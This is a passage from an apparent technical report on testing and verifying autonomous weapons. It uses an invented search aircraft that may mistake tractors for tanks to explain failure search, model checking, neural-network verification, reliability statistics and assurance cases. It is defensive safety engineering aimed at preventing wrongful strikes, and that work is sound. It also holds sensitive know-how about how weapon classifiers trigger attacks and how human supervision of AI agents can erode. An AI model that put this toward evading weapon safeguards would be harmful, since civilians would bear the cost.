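Suppose a tester wants to know when the search aircraft mistakes a tractor with a front loader for a tank. The tester varies the altitude from 600 to 1,000 metres and the viewing direction through 360 degrees. The classifier's tank score guides the search for these mistakes, and the aircraft attacks when the score reaches 0.90.

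The first 12 runs cover 600, 800 and 1,000 metres from four directions. Eleven score between 0.35 and 0.48, and the other, at 800 metres and 90 degrees, scores 0.61. The aircraft never attacks, so a tester who recorded only passes and failures would have no reason to look further, but the search program concentrates on the run with the highest score.

| Run | Altitude | Direction | Tank score | Result |
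|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 800 m | 60° | 0.74 | no attack |
| 14 | 800 m | 70° | 0.93 | attack |
| 15 | 800 m | 65° | 0.88 | no attack |
| 16 | 800 m | 67.5° | 0.91 | attack |
| 17 | 800 m | 80° | 0.84 | no attack |
| 18 | 800 m | 75° | 0.91 | attack |
| 19 | 800 m | 77.5° | 0.88 | no attack |

The search finds the failure on run 14, and the next five runs locate its edges by repeatedly halving the gap between an attack and a non-attack. The aircraft attacks the tractor from a band of directions about 10 degrees wide. Six more runs at 70 degrees, which bring the total to 25, show that the attacks occur over about 75 metres of altitude. If the failure region is roughly rectangular, it fills about 0.5 percent of the test space, so random testing would need an average of about 190 runs to hit it once. A grid as fine as the final steps of the search would need 2,448 runs.

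Runs 15 and 16 are almost the same scene with different results, which helps engineers find the cause. If the loader arm lines up with the cab at 67.5 degrees but not at 65, they have a good explanation to test.

The search succeeded because the score had begun to rise at 90 degrees. If it had stayed near 0.40 until the aircraft was within a few degrees of the failure, the first 12 runs would have given no hint of it. Halving the gap also assumes that the result changes only once between two runs. The search would have missed a second, narrower band between 60 and 65 degrees.

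### Accelerated testing for road vehicles

Learning programs have trouble with road traffic because most of it is uneventful. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a program only on the moments that affected safety. It learned when simulated drivers should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The researchers then tested a real automated car on test tracks among these simulated vehicles. They estimated its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic.

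They had to correct for the extra danger using importance sampling. If a particular cut-in occurs once in 10,000 encounters on real roads but once in ten in the test, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the same technique for aviation, and notes that neither it nor stress testing guarantees how a system will perform, because neither covers every scenario. A weapon tester could make this correction for weather or civilian traffic, but not for enemy tactics whose frequency is unknown.

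*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that adjusts the danger during the test. When the car being tested handles its surroundings well, the other vehicles, which can be virtual or physical, become more aggressive.

### Recent searches for drone failures

Realistic flight simulators are slow, so some researchers use a faster approximation to choose which scenarios to simulate fully. In *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, Shrinah and Eder (2025) used a simplified simulator that ran about ten times as fast, and they won that year's international drone-testing competitions.

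Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced the simplified simulator with a small neural network that predicts how close a drone will come to two obstacles. They counted a test as critical if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Of 2,716 semi-random layouts for one simple mission, 265 (about 10 percent) were critical. They then used the network to choose 900 layouts for three other missions, and 375 (42 percent) were critical.

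Part of this difference may come from the change of missions. Training and checking the network also required the 2,716 simulations, and when those are included, 18 percent of all runs were critical. The method is therefore most useful when testers can reuse the network. The network's typical error was 0.50 metres on the original mission but 0.71 to 1.46 metres on the new ones, which is large compared with the 1.5-metre limit. Under the 2026 competition's scoring, the method had the most varied obstacle layouts on all three missions, but came third or last out of four for variety in the drone's flight paths. Similarly, a thousand different villages could all lead the search aircraft to make the same mistake.

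In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) used fuzzing, or feeding a system many varied and unexpected inputs, to look for failures in how a search-and-rescue drone changes modes. Their program combined flight modes, operator commands, delays and disturbances such as wind in 11,160 simulated tests, which took 248 hours. Seventy-seven of the tests ended in failure. The program grouped the failures by cause and ran more tests around examples from each group. This produced 11 distinct cases: eight real faults and three errors in the test oracle.

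One fault made the drone ignore an operator's commands to take control during take-off. It ignored every command given in the first second, 65 percent of those given between one and five seconds, and none after five seconds. The commands failed only in a flight mode that the drone used briefly at the start of take-off. A single test six seconds after take-off began would have missed the fault.

The drone's developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. This is good evidence that ordinary testing can miss timing faults, although it comes from one drone, built by the same research group as the test method.

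Publicly documented military work is less advanced. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) proposes adapting a tool that searches for failures in automatic car brakes to test military drones. Testers would replace collision distance with a score for how badly jamming or false navigation signals affect the drone. The white paper lists tests under such conditions as a next step.

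### What the simulator and the score leave out

A search can find only failures that its simulator can produce. If none of the simulated tractors has a front loader, a million runs will not reveal the mistake above. A search can also find false failures caused by errors in the simulator. If a rendering fault removes a tractor's wheels at one angle, the classifier may give it a high tank score, and the search will keep returning to that angle.

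A search can also miss failures that its score doesn't measure. For example, a search for tractors that score highly as tanks would miss an aircraft that runs out of fuel while circling a tractor. Testers therefore need several scores, but Mullins and colleagues caution that using more of them at once makes the search less focused.

Testers can sometimes make a search exhaustive by narrowing what they look for. Scheidt suggested concentrating on faults that would destroy a vehicle before a person could intervene. In one of his examples, a program took 4.17 seconds to test every combination of failures that could cause a catastrophe within one second.

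### Model checking

A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. It starts from the initial state, adds every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and stops when no new ones appear. If one of the states breaks a rule, the program prints the steps that led there. If none does, it has proved that the model never breaks the rule.

Consider the rule that the search aircraft must not release a missile after receiving an abort order. Suppose the planner checks for messages, compares its options, and then sends the release command. A model needs only four variables: which of these three steps the planner is on, whether an abort order has arrived, whether the planner has read it, and whether the missile has gone. They have 24 possible combinations. The model checker finds this sequence:

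1. The planner checks for messages and finds none.
2. An abort order arrives.
3. The planner compares its options and chooses to attack.
4. The aircraft releases the missile.

If comparing the options takes 0.2 seconds, and one abort order arrives at a random moment in a ten-minute mission with one attack, the chance of this sequence is one in 3,000. Flight tests would probably miss it. The model checker finds it at once because it checks every possible order of events, however unlikely. Engineers could fix the fault by making the release mechanism check for an abort order and fire in one indivisible step. They would then run the model checker again to prove that the new design obeys the rule.

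### Proofs about very large numbers of states

Early model checkers listed states one by one, which became impractical as models grew. Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, showed how to handle more than 10^20 states by describing whole sets of them with formulas. They stored the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions, and demonstrated the method on a simple circuit.

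The aircraft's record of which of the 100 squares it has searched can take about 10^30 forms. In half of them, the number of searched squares is even. A diagram with 199 questions describes that half exactly, because at each square it needs to track only whether the count so far is odd or even.

Engineers can also prove some rules without examining most of the variables. Suppose the release mechanism blocks every release unless the altimeter is working normally. That is enough to prove that the aircraft cannot fire with a failed altimeter under any of the 1.2 billion combinations of conditions in the other 19 components.

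A large number of states therefore doesn't by itself prevent a proof. The difficulty depends more on whether the relevant behaviour can be described briefly, and some behaviour can't be, at least with these diagrams. Randal Bryant, a computer scientist who developed them, proved in 1991 that the diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the length of the numbers.

Engineers still find it hard to verify whole autonomous systems. Chambers and colleagues call formal verification impractical for complex drone software that keeps changing, and see it as limited to well-defined components. Mullins and colleagues add that a model checker needs a complete model of the software, which testers of a proprietary system may not have. Engineers often use simplified models to avoid both problems, but the proof then covers only the simplified version.

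### Reachability analysis

Position and speed vary continuously, so no program can list all their possible values. In reachability analysis, engineers instead calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach.

Suppose the search aircraft must stay out of a village, and begins to turn away when it measures a distance of 300 metres. It flies at 38 to 42 metres a second, may take up to two seconds to begin the turn, and has a turning radius of at most 150 metres. Its position error is at most 10 metres. The farthest it can travel towards the village, including the position error, is:

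10 + (2 × 42) + 150 = 244 metres

The aircraft cannot enter the village under these assumptions. This one calculation covers infinitely many combinations of speed, delay and position. For more complex motion, software calculates the region of possible states in short time steps and rounds it outwards so that it never leaves any out. The rounding can cause false alarms, in which the region touches the village although the real aircraft could not reach it.

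### Verifying neural networks

A neural-network verifier applies a similar idea to a classifier. If each of the 196,608 colour values in a picture of a tractor can rise or fall by 1, there are about 10^93,806 possible pictures. The verifier calculates the range of possible outputs for the first layer of the network, then for the next, and so on to the tank score. If the highest possible score is 0.87, none of those pictures can trigger an attack.

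The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units always give the same output, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two outputs as independent will calculate a range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. The verifier can reduce them by splitting the problem into cases, for example one in which a unit passes a signal on and one in which it outputs zero, but each split can double the number of cases.

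In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that this problem is NP-complete for a common kind of network, so no known method is fast in every case. They verified properties of networks built for a version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, each with 300 units and five inputs, far fewer than an image classifier has. Later tools have verified properties of image networks with millions of parameters, and an annual competition has included one with 138 million. Verifying the largest networks is feasible mainly when the question is narrow, such as whether changing a few pixels can alter the label. A verifier may succeed when each colour value can change by 1 and fail on the same network when each can change by 10.

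Verification is also limited by the property being proved, and larger and faster verifiers would not change that. All 10^93,806 pictures look identical to a person, and a proof about them does not cover the same tractor from another angle. Nobody can write a formula that defines a tank in terms of pixels. The verifier checks whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct, so it could prove that the classifier will call a particular tractor a tank after every tiny change. Engineers can more easily prove properties of the software around the classifier, such as a runtime monitor that blocks releases outside the search area.

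### AI-written proofs

Engineers can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle and have a small program check every step. This used to take a lot of work. Klein and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that it took about 20 person-years to prove that an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code met its specification. DARPA later funded work that used the kernel on an uncrewed helicopter.

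AI models can now write long proofs of this kind, which could greatly reduce the work involved. Nobody has to trust the model or follow its reasoning, because the checking program rejects any invalid step. If a proof took days instead of years, developers who issue weekly updates could prove each version again. They could also feasibly verify much more of a weapon's conventional software, including its mode changes and message handling.

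People would still have to check that the theorem is the one they need. If one assumption puts the aircraft's speed below 38 metres a second and another puts it above 42, the assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion then follows from them, so the checking program would accept a proof that the aircraft never harms a civilian. Testers can guard against this by asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once. They can also deliberately add a fault to the software and confirm that the proof fails.

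AI cannot prove a false statement either, so if the classifier does mistake a tractor for a tank, engineers have to repair the classifier or restrict the weapon's use.

A correct proof of a sensible theorem can still fail to protect anyone if the model omits something important. The calculation for the village assumed still air. In a tailwind of 15 metres a second, the aircraft could travel more than 350 metres before turning back, which would take it over the houses. Researchers had also proved that Wi-Fi's procedure for setting up an encrypted connection was secure, but *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) described a way to break the encryption. The proof was valid, but its model did not include the moment when a device installs its key, and an attacker could make the device reinstall a key already in use.

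### Comparing simulations with field trials

To find out whether a simulator or model matches reality, testers should record its predictions before the flight tests. They need to fly some scenarios in which it predicts success, as well as those in which a search has found failures. If they test only the predicted failures, they can discover that it predicts failures that don't happen, but not that it misses real ones.

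Chambers and colleagues repeated their tests for six of the eight simulated faults outdoors with a real six-rotor drone, changing only the flight coordinates. They left out one fault because they could not control satellite-navigation conditions outdoors, and another because it could have caused a crash. Evidence about failures that are hard or dangerous to reproduce may therefore come only from simulation.

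Comparing measured quantities tells us more about a simulator's accuracy than comparing passes and failures. Suppose the search aircraft must detect a tank from at least 1,000 metres. In four scenarios, the simulator predicts detection at 1,210, 1,180, 1,240 and 1,190 metres, but in flight the aircraft detects the tank at 1,060, 1,040, 1,075 and 1,035 metres. All the results pass, so a pass-or-fail comparison would show perfect agreement. The distances show that the simulator overestimates the detection range by about 150 metres every time.

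Testers can look for the cause of a failure by recreating the flight in the simulator. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that takes a real drone's flight log and adjusts simulated obstacles to reproduce the flight. It then varies the scene to look for more dangerous versions. Because different scenes could produce the same path, testers should check the recreated scene against a second flight that they did not use to build it.

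Testers can also run the same scenario in several simulators. If two predict an attack and a third does not, the scenario is a good candidate for a real flight. Agreement among the simulators is weaker evidence, because all three might use the same poor model of fog.

Testers can also combine real and simulated objects in one test. Scheidt describes flights at a US Army test centre in early 2014 that combined small real aircraft with simulated vehicles. This provides real wind and real flight mechanics without putting anyone in front of a weapon. It tests the camera only if the testers insert pictures of the simulated vehicles into the video, and then those pictures need checking too.

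Scheidt's rule is that a simulator should be at least as detailed as the information the vehicle reasons about. A planner that receives only labels and map squares can work in a simple simulated world, while a classifier needs pictures with realistic haze, shadows and sensor noise. If haze explains the missing 150 metres, testers have to add it to the simulator and repeat the search for the tractor mistake, because haze may change the angles and altitudes at which the mistake occurs.

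## Calculating how much confidence trials give

Suppose the search aircraft flies 30 live missions without a failure. An aircraft that fails on one mission in 20 would still have a 21 percent chance of doing this, so the tester can't yet conclude that failures are rare. The tester can calculate the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the results and compare it with the rate that officials have agreed to tolerate.

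### Trials without a failure

Let p be the probability that a trial ends in failure. If the trials do not affect each other, the probability that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs so many clean trials that a weapon with that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing them:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of trials:

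n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate p of 1 percent, n is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. When p is small, n is close to 3/p. The last column of the table assumes two live flights a day.

| Clean trials | Failure rate they rule out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% or more | 15 days |
| 299 | 1% or more | 5 months |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more | 4 years |
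| About 3 million | One in a million or more | 4,100 years |

The 95 percent confidence figure means that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 percent or more would pass the 299-trial test at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that this aircraft's failure rate is below 1 percent, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

If the test allows one failure, the tester has to include the probability of getting exactly one:

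(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a weapon fails less than 1 percent of the time takes 299 trials if no failures are allowed, 473 if one is allowed and 628 if two are allowed. Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures before the trials start. If they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, but respond to a single failure by extending the test to 473 trials and passing the weapon if it doesn't fail again, a weapon that fails 1 percent of the time has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

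A test that allows no failures also rejects many weapons that meet the requirement. An aircraft that fails on 0.5 percent of missions, half the 1 percent allowed, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. It would need a failure rate of about 0.075 percent to have an 80 percent chance.

### Butler and Finelli on ultra-reliable software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Software at that limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

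The two NASA researchers examined several possible shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This helps most when the software makes decisions rarely. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. An aircraft selects targets much less often than it adjusts its control surfaces, so a simulator could skip the hours of uneventful flight. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that someone also has to check whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than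 running the software. An expert could need several minutes to judge a doubtful attack.

Running a million simulated copies in real time would also shorten the wait to about 14 months, but the result would then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Testers can still show that an aircraft fails on fewer than 1 percent of missions, a far looser requirement than one in a billion, but they cannot show by trials alone that a wrongful attack is a one-in-a-million event.

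Militaries already accept some risks they cannot measure by testing. Sparrow and colleagues note that the US Department of Defense fields systems containing explosives or propellants once analysis puts the chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million. Engineers can estimate such small risks for explosives because they understand the chemistry, but they have no comparable theory for neural networks.

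### Driverless cars since 2016

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars had no higher death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

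Proving more ambitious claims takes far more driving. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 percent safer than people, a company would need 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of proving that they were safer at all. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before releasing the cars, developers could not show by test driving alone that the cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

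At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reported that these taxis had covered 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has published detailed results for the first 220.6 million. Over that distance, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 50.

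An outside study supports the general finding. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police.

These data show that a large improvement in a fairly common outcome can become clear after a feasible amount of driving. There are not yet enough data to answer the question about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles of human driving would have led to only about three deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its figures also combine many software versions, because dividing the miles among them would weaken the statistics. Most importantly, the company collected this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads,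 and the equivalent for a weapon would be to measure its failure rate by using it in a war.

### Why the assumptions fail for weapons

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an online discussion in which Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, set out the assumptions behind the figure of 275 million miles. The calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, that the trials are independent, and that distance driven without an accident is the only evidence. These assumptions are only roughly true of taxis, and much less true of weapons.

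Test flights often resemble each other too closely to be independent. Suppose the search aircraft flies ten missions a day for 30 days, always over the same test range. If each day's weather determines whether all ten missions succeed or all ten fail, the tester has 30 independent trials instead of 300. After a perfect record, the failure rate could then be as high as 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

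The aircraft may also change during the test. If its developers issue an update every week, two flights a day give 14 trials of each version. Even if all 14 succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 19 percent. The tester can count flights of earlier versions only if they can show that the update did not affect the behaviour in question. The same applies when engineers repair a fault, and they can't simply delete the failure from the record, because the repair may have introduced another fault. The aircraft's stored memory can also change its behaviour from one flight to the next.

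The least realistic assumption is that the test conditions match those of a future war. Suppose the aircraft fails on 0.5 percent of missions in clear air and 20 percent in fog. If 2 percent of the trials are in fog, the overall failure rate is 0.9 percent. If the next war is fought in winter, with fog on 40 percent of missions, the rate rises to 8.3 percent. The tester could have measured the first figure accurately and still misled the commander. No one knows the proportions in advance, because they depend on where the war is, when it starts and what both sides do.

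An enemy also deliberately changes how often each situation occurs. Haugh and colleagues suggest that illusions of nearby objects could repeatedly trigger an uncrewed aircraft's collision avoidance. Such illusions might never occur by accident in 3,000 peacetime flights, so the tester would report a failure rate below 0.1 percent, but an enemy who discovered the trick could use it on every mission. Random trials therefore cannot establish an upper limit on the failure rate against an opponent who chooses the situation.

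### Identical aircraft that fail together

Testers can learn little about a fleet from the failure rate of one aircraft. Suppose two fleets each send 20 search aircraft together on every raid, and each aircraft fails on 1 percent of raids. In the first fleet the failures are independent, perhaps because they come from worn parts. In the second they come from a flaw in the shared software, which makes all 20 aircraft fail together whenever the enemy uses a certain kind of decoy.

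| Result of one raid | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of aircraft that fail | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that at least five fail | 1 in 730,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 1 in 10^40 | 1% |

Over 100 raids, both fleets average 20 failures. In the first fleet, the failures are spread over about 18 raids, and the other aircraft can usually make up for the loss. In the second, all 20 typically happen on the same raid. If the failures are wrongful attacks, the second fleet could make 20 strikes on civilian vehicles within minutes, before anyone has understood the first strike.

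If a fleet of 20 aircraft flies 15 raids without a failure, the tester has 300 flights but only 15 trials of whether the decoy defeats the software, because a shared flaw would affect every aircraft in the raid. A shared failure could still occur on up to 18 percent of raids.

Commanders could reduce the risk by giving the aircraft software from different developers, but they would have to pay for each version and test it. The versions may also contain the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Even 100 years of testing would probably miss a joint failure that happens once in 10 million hours.

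### Using earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a weapon before its trials begin. Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with the results, but if their starting belief is optimistic, their final confidence can come mostly from that belief rather than from the trials. In conservative Bayesian inference, testers state only the belief that the earlier evidence supports and assume the worst about everything else.

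Suppose proofs, simulations and experience with a similar aircraft justify 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 percent. The least favourable belief that fits this statement puts the 90 percent at exactly 0.1 percent. It puts the other 10 percent just above 1 percent, because an unacceptable aircraft is most likely to get through the trials if it is only slightly too unreliable. After n clean trials, the probability that the failure rate is no more than 1 percent is at least:

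(0.9 × 0.999^n) / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

Confidence reaches 95 percent after 83 clean trials. The number of trials saved depends heavily on the starting belief. If the earlier evidence justifies only 70 percent confidence, the tester needs 232 trials, and at 50 percent, 326.

The tester therefore has to justify the 90 percent, which may be harder than flying more missions. Experience with a similar aircraft, for instance, may be weak evidence about a new classifier. A single failure can remove the benefit. The tester did not specify how the 90 percent was spread between 0 and 0.1 percent, so in the worst case all of it was a belief that the aircraft was perfect, which the failure has disproved. To continue, the tester would have to justify a more detailed starting belief.

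### Making simulated and live runs more informative

Weapon testers can use importance sampling in simulation, as researchers have done for driverless cars. Suppose testers expect radio jamming in fog on one mission in 1,000, and the aircraft fails on 20 percent of those missions. With ordinary random sampling, they would see one such failure in every 5,000 runs on average. If they instead simulate jamming in fog in 500 of 1,000 runs, they would see about 100 failures. After correcting for how often they simulated the combination, they would estimate that jamming in fog causes failure on 0.02 percent of all missions.

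The 500 runs without this combination give a much less precise estimate. Even if every one succeeds, the failure rate in all other conditions could still be as high as 0.6 percent, 30 times the figure for jamming in fog. The correction also depends on how often the combination is assumed to occur. If an enemy jams radios on every foggy day and the combination occurs on 5 percent of missions, it would cause 1 percent of missions to fail. The tester can calculate this without new runs, provided that the simulator represents jamming and fog accurately.

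Live flights allow the same kind of recalculation if the failure rate is estimated separately for each condition. A commander who knows the failure rates in clear air and in fog can combine them using the local forecast. But showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent in each of the four kinds of weather in the factor table takes 4 × 299 = 1,196 trials without a failure, and showing it for every pairing of weather and light takes 4,784.

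Testing each condition separately also gives a bad weapon more chances to pass. If the aircraft fails 1 percent of the time in all four kinds of weather, there is an 18 percent chance that it completes the 299 trials without a failure in at least one of them. To reduce this chance to 5 percent, the tester needs 435 trials without a failure in each kind of weather.

Small samples can make results misleading. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, but slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles. Waymo (2026) calculated that a typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. Drivers with the human crash rate would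 have a 30 percent chance of having none, so the apparent 100 percent improvement could be due to chance.

Repeating the same mission shows how much the aircraft's behaviour varies by chance. Suppose a tester flies 20 simulated missions ten times each and records 20 failures. If two missions failed all ten times, engineers can study the two situations that the aircraft can't handle. If the failures are scattered across the missions, the cause is more likely to be sensor noise or randomness in the planner. Richard and colleagues caution that variation matters more along a chain of steps, because each output becomes the next input. If the aircraft makes its usual choice 99 percent of the time at each of 40 decision points, it will make the usual choice at all 40 in only 67 percent of its missions.

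Repeating a mission uses up runs that could have covered new situations. Two hundred different missions would reveal more kinds of failure than 20 missions flown ten times each, but the tester would not know which failures would happen again.

### Wording the claims

Testers can still make useful claims if they say exactly which system they tested, under which conditions, and what they counted as a failure. The results in this table are invented.

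| Claim that goes too far | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is 99 percent reliable | Version 12 had no failures in 299 independent missions, which we chose at random from the daytime desert missions in the test plan. For such missions, this rules out a failure rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence |
| Thirty perfect live flights show that the aircraft is ready | Thirty perfect live flights leave a failure rate of up to 9.5 percent possible |
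| After a million clean simulated missions, wrongful attacks are practically impossible | In this simulator, and with this mix of missions, wrongful attacks happen on fewer than three missions in a million, with 95 percent confidence |
| An enemy cannot fool the classifier | Six specialists with full access to the classifier spent four weeks trying to cause a wrongful attack and did not succeed. We cannot convert this into a failure rate |
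| The fleet will lose few missions | The failure rate is for one aircraft. We have not estimated how often several will fail together |

The number of trials has to include only the occasions when the event in the claim could have happened. If the aircraft had a vehicle in its sights on only 60 of its 299 missions, the tester has 60 trials of whether it attacks the wrong vehicle. With no wrongful attacks in those 60 trials, the rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent per opportunity. The statement "no wrongful attacks in 299 missions" would be true, but it would make the evidence look about five times as strong as it is.

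If a commander asks for the failure rate in combat, the tester should decline to give a single number. The tester can instead give the measured rate for each condition, list the untested conditions, and calculate the overall rate under several forecasts of the war. In the fog example, the overall failure rate would be 0.9 percent if 2 percent of missions were foggy and 8.3 percent if 40 percent were, before allowing for anything the enemy might do.

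## Deciding whether to field, and when to test again

Testers who decline to give a single failure rate for combat still have to help someone decide whether to field the search aircraft. In the process Richard and colleagues describe, testing produces data, and evaluation means judging those data against criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organisation, then makes the decision by weighing the evaluation against military need, cost and schedule. That authority will not read thousands of flight logs, so the testers have to explain why their evidence supports approval.

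### An assurance case for the search aircraft

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. In an invented example, the overall claim is that version 12 of the aircraft is acceptable for daytime searches of one desert region, on missions of up to an hour. The testers divide this into smaller claims and, for each one, write down the evidence, why it supports the claim, and what doubt remains.

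| Claim | Evidence | Connecting argument | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It releases missiles only inside the search area | A computer-checked proof of the release software, and 2,000 simulated flights with false navigation signals | No missile can leave without permission from the software that the proof covers | Two navigation sources could be wrong in the same way |
| It makes an unintended engagement on fewer than 1 percent of missions | 299 clean missions, chosen at random from the test plan | The test missions resemble the expected ones, and the software has not changed since | The enemy may have decoys that the testers did not |
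| It holds fire when people are within 150 metres of the aim point | 5,000 simulated attack runs, and 60 live ones with heated dummies | In the live runs, the aircraft detected the dummies at the distances the simulator had predicted | Real people may shelter under a lorry |

The connecting argument needs the closest reading. If the aircraft flew its 299 missions with an empty memory, but crews in the field don't clear the memory between flights, the argument in the second row fails. The claim is still clear and the flight data are accurate, but the data don't describe the aircraft as crews use it.

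Doubts also add up. If officials think that each of the three claims has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85 percent. With ten such claims, it could be as low as 50 percent.

Britain's armed forces have long required a similar document, called a safety case, but having one does not guarantee safety. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that its safety case had been worthless as a safeguard. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved. Writing down the doubts makes both mistakes harder to make. It also helps to have the case reviewed by someone who gains nothing from approval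 and whose job is to find flaws in the argument.

### Eight assumptions that AI agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined in August 2026 how well such arguments hold for AI agents in military headquarters. The question had become practical in June, when the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a planned set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously.

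The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They then identified eight assumptions behind these practices about the system under test, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight.

The review covers command and control, but leaves out rule-based systems and conventional machine learning. The researchers inferred the problems from the properties of agents and from published descriptions of the methods, without running experiments. They note that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of these problems. Applying their list to the search aircraft goes beyond what they studied, but the list is a useful check on the assurance case.

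| Assumption | Does it hold for the search aircraft? |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes | Yes for mode changes, doubtful for the classifier |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | They know the sensors, but the enemy influences what the sensors detect |
| The list of connected systems is fixed | Yes, until the aircraft joins a team or a new network |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Only if crews reset the memory before each mission |
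| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Not if the aircraft learns in service |
| The objective stays fixed | Yes, because the planner cannot set its own goals |
| Tests of components predict how the whole will behave | Not in the barn scenario |
| A person can supervise the system | Doubtful if the radio fails, or if one operator has ten aircraft |

The review identifies the problem of supervision but does not assess remedies. Operators approve more of a system's recommendations as the system improves, but also as approval becomes a habit, so a high approval rate is poor evidence of either. Testers could distinguish the two in a simulator by mixing 20 deliberately bad attack requests with 500 ordinary ones. If an operator rejects only eight of the 20, human oversight stops about 40 percent of such attacks.

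Richard and colleagues conclude that the published record does not support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave. They think four narrower kinds of claim can survive if the methods for testing them mature. Applied to the aircraft, the testers would claim that:

- it is reliable within a declared mission envelope
- they can recognise an unacceptable trajectory even if the final result looks fine
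- software checks the most dangerous actions against explicit rules before they happen
- they have measured how much behaviour varies between identical runs

Where testers can't produce evidence, Richard and colleagues want someone named as responsible for the remaining uncertainty and a stated condition under which the approval expires.

### Limiting area, duration, targets and conditions

An operating envelope is the declared places, times, conditions and targets for which a system is approved. The search aircraft's might look like this.

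| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Area | A box of desert 10 kilometres square, with no villages inside it |
| Duration | One hour from the commander's last assessment of the area |
| Targets | Two models of tank, with warm engines |
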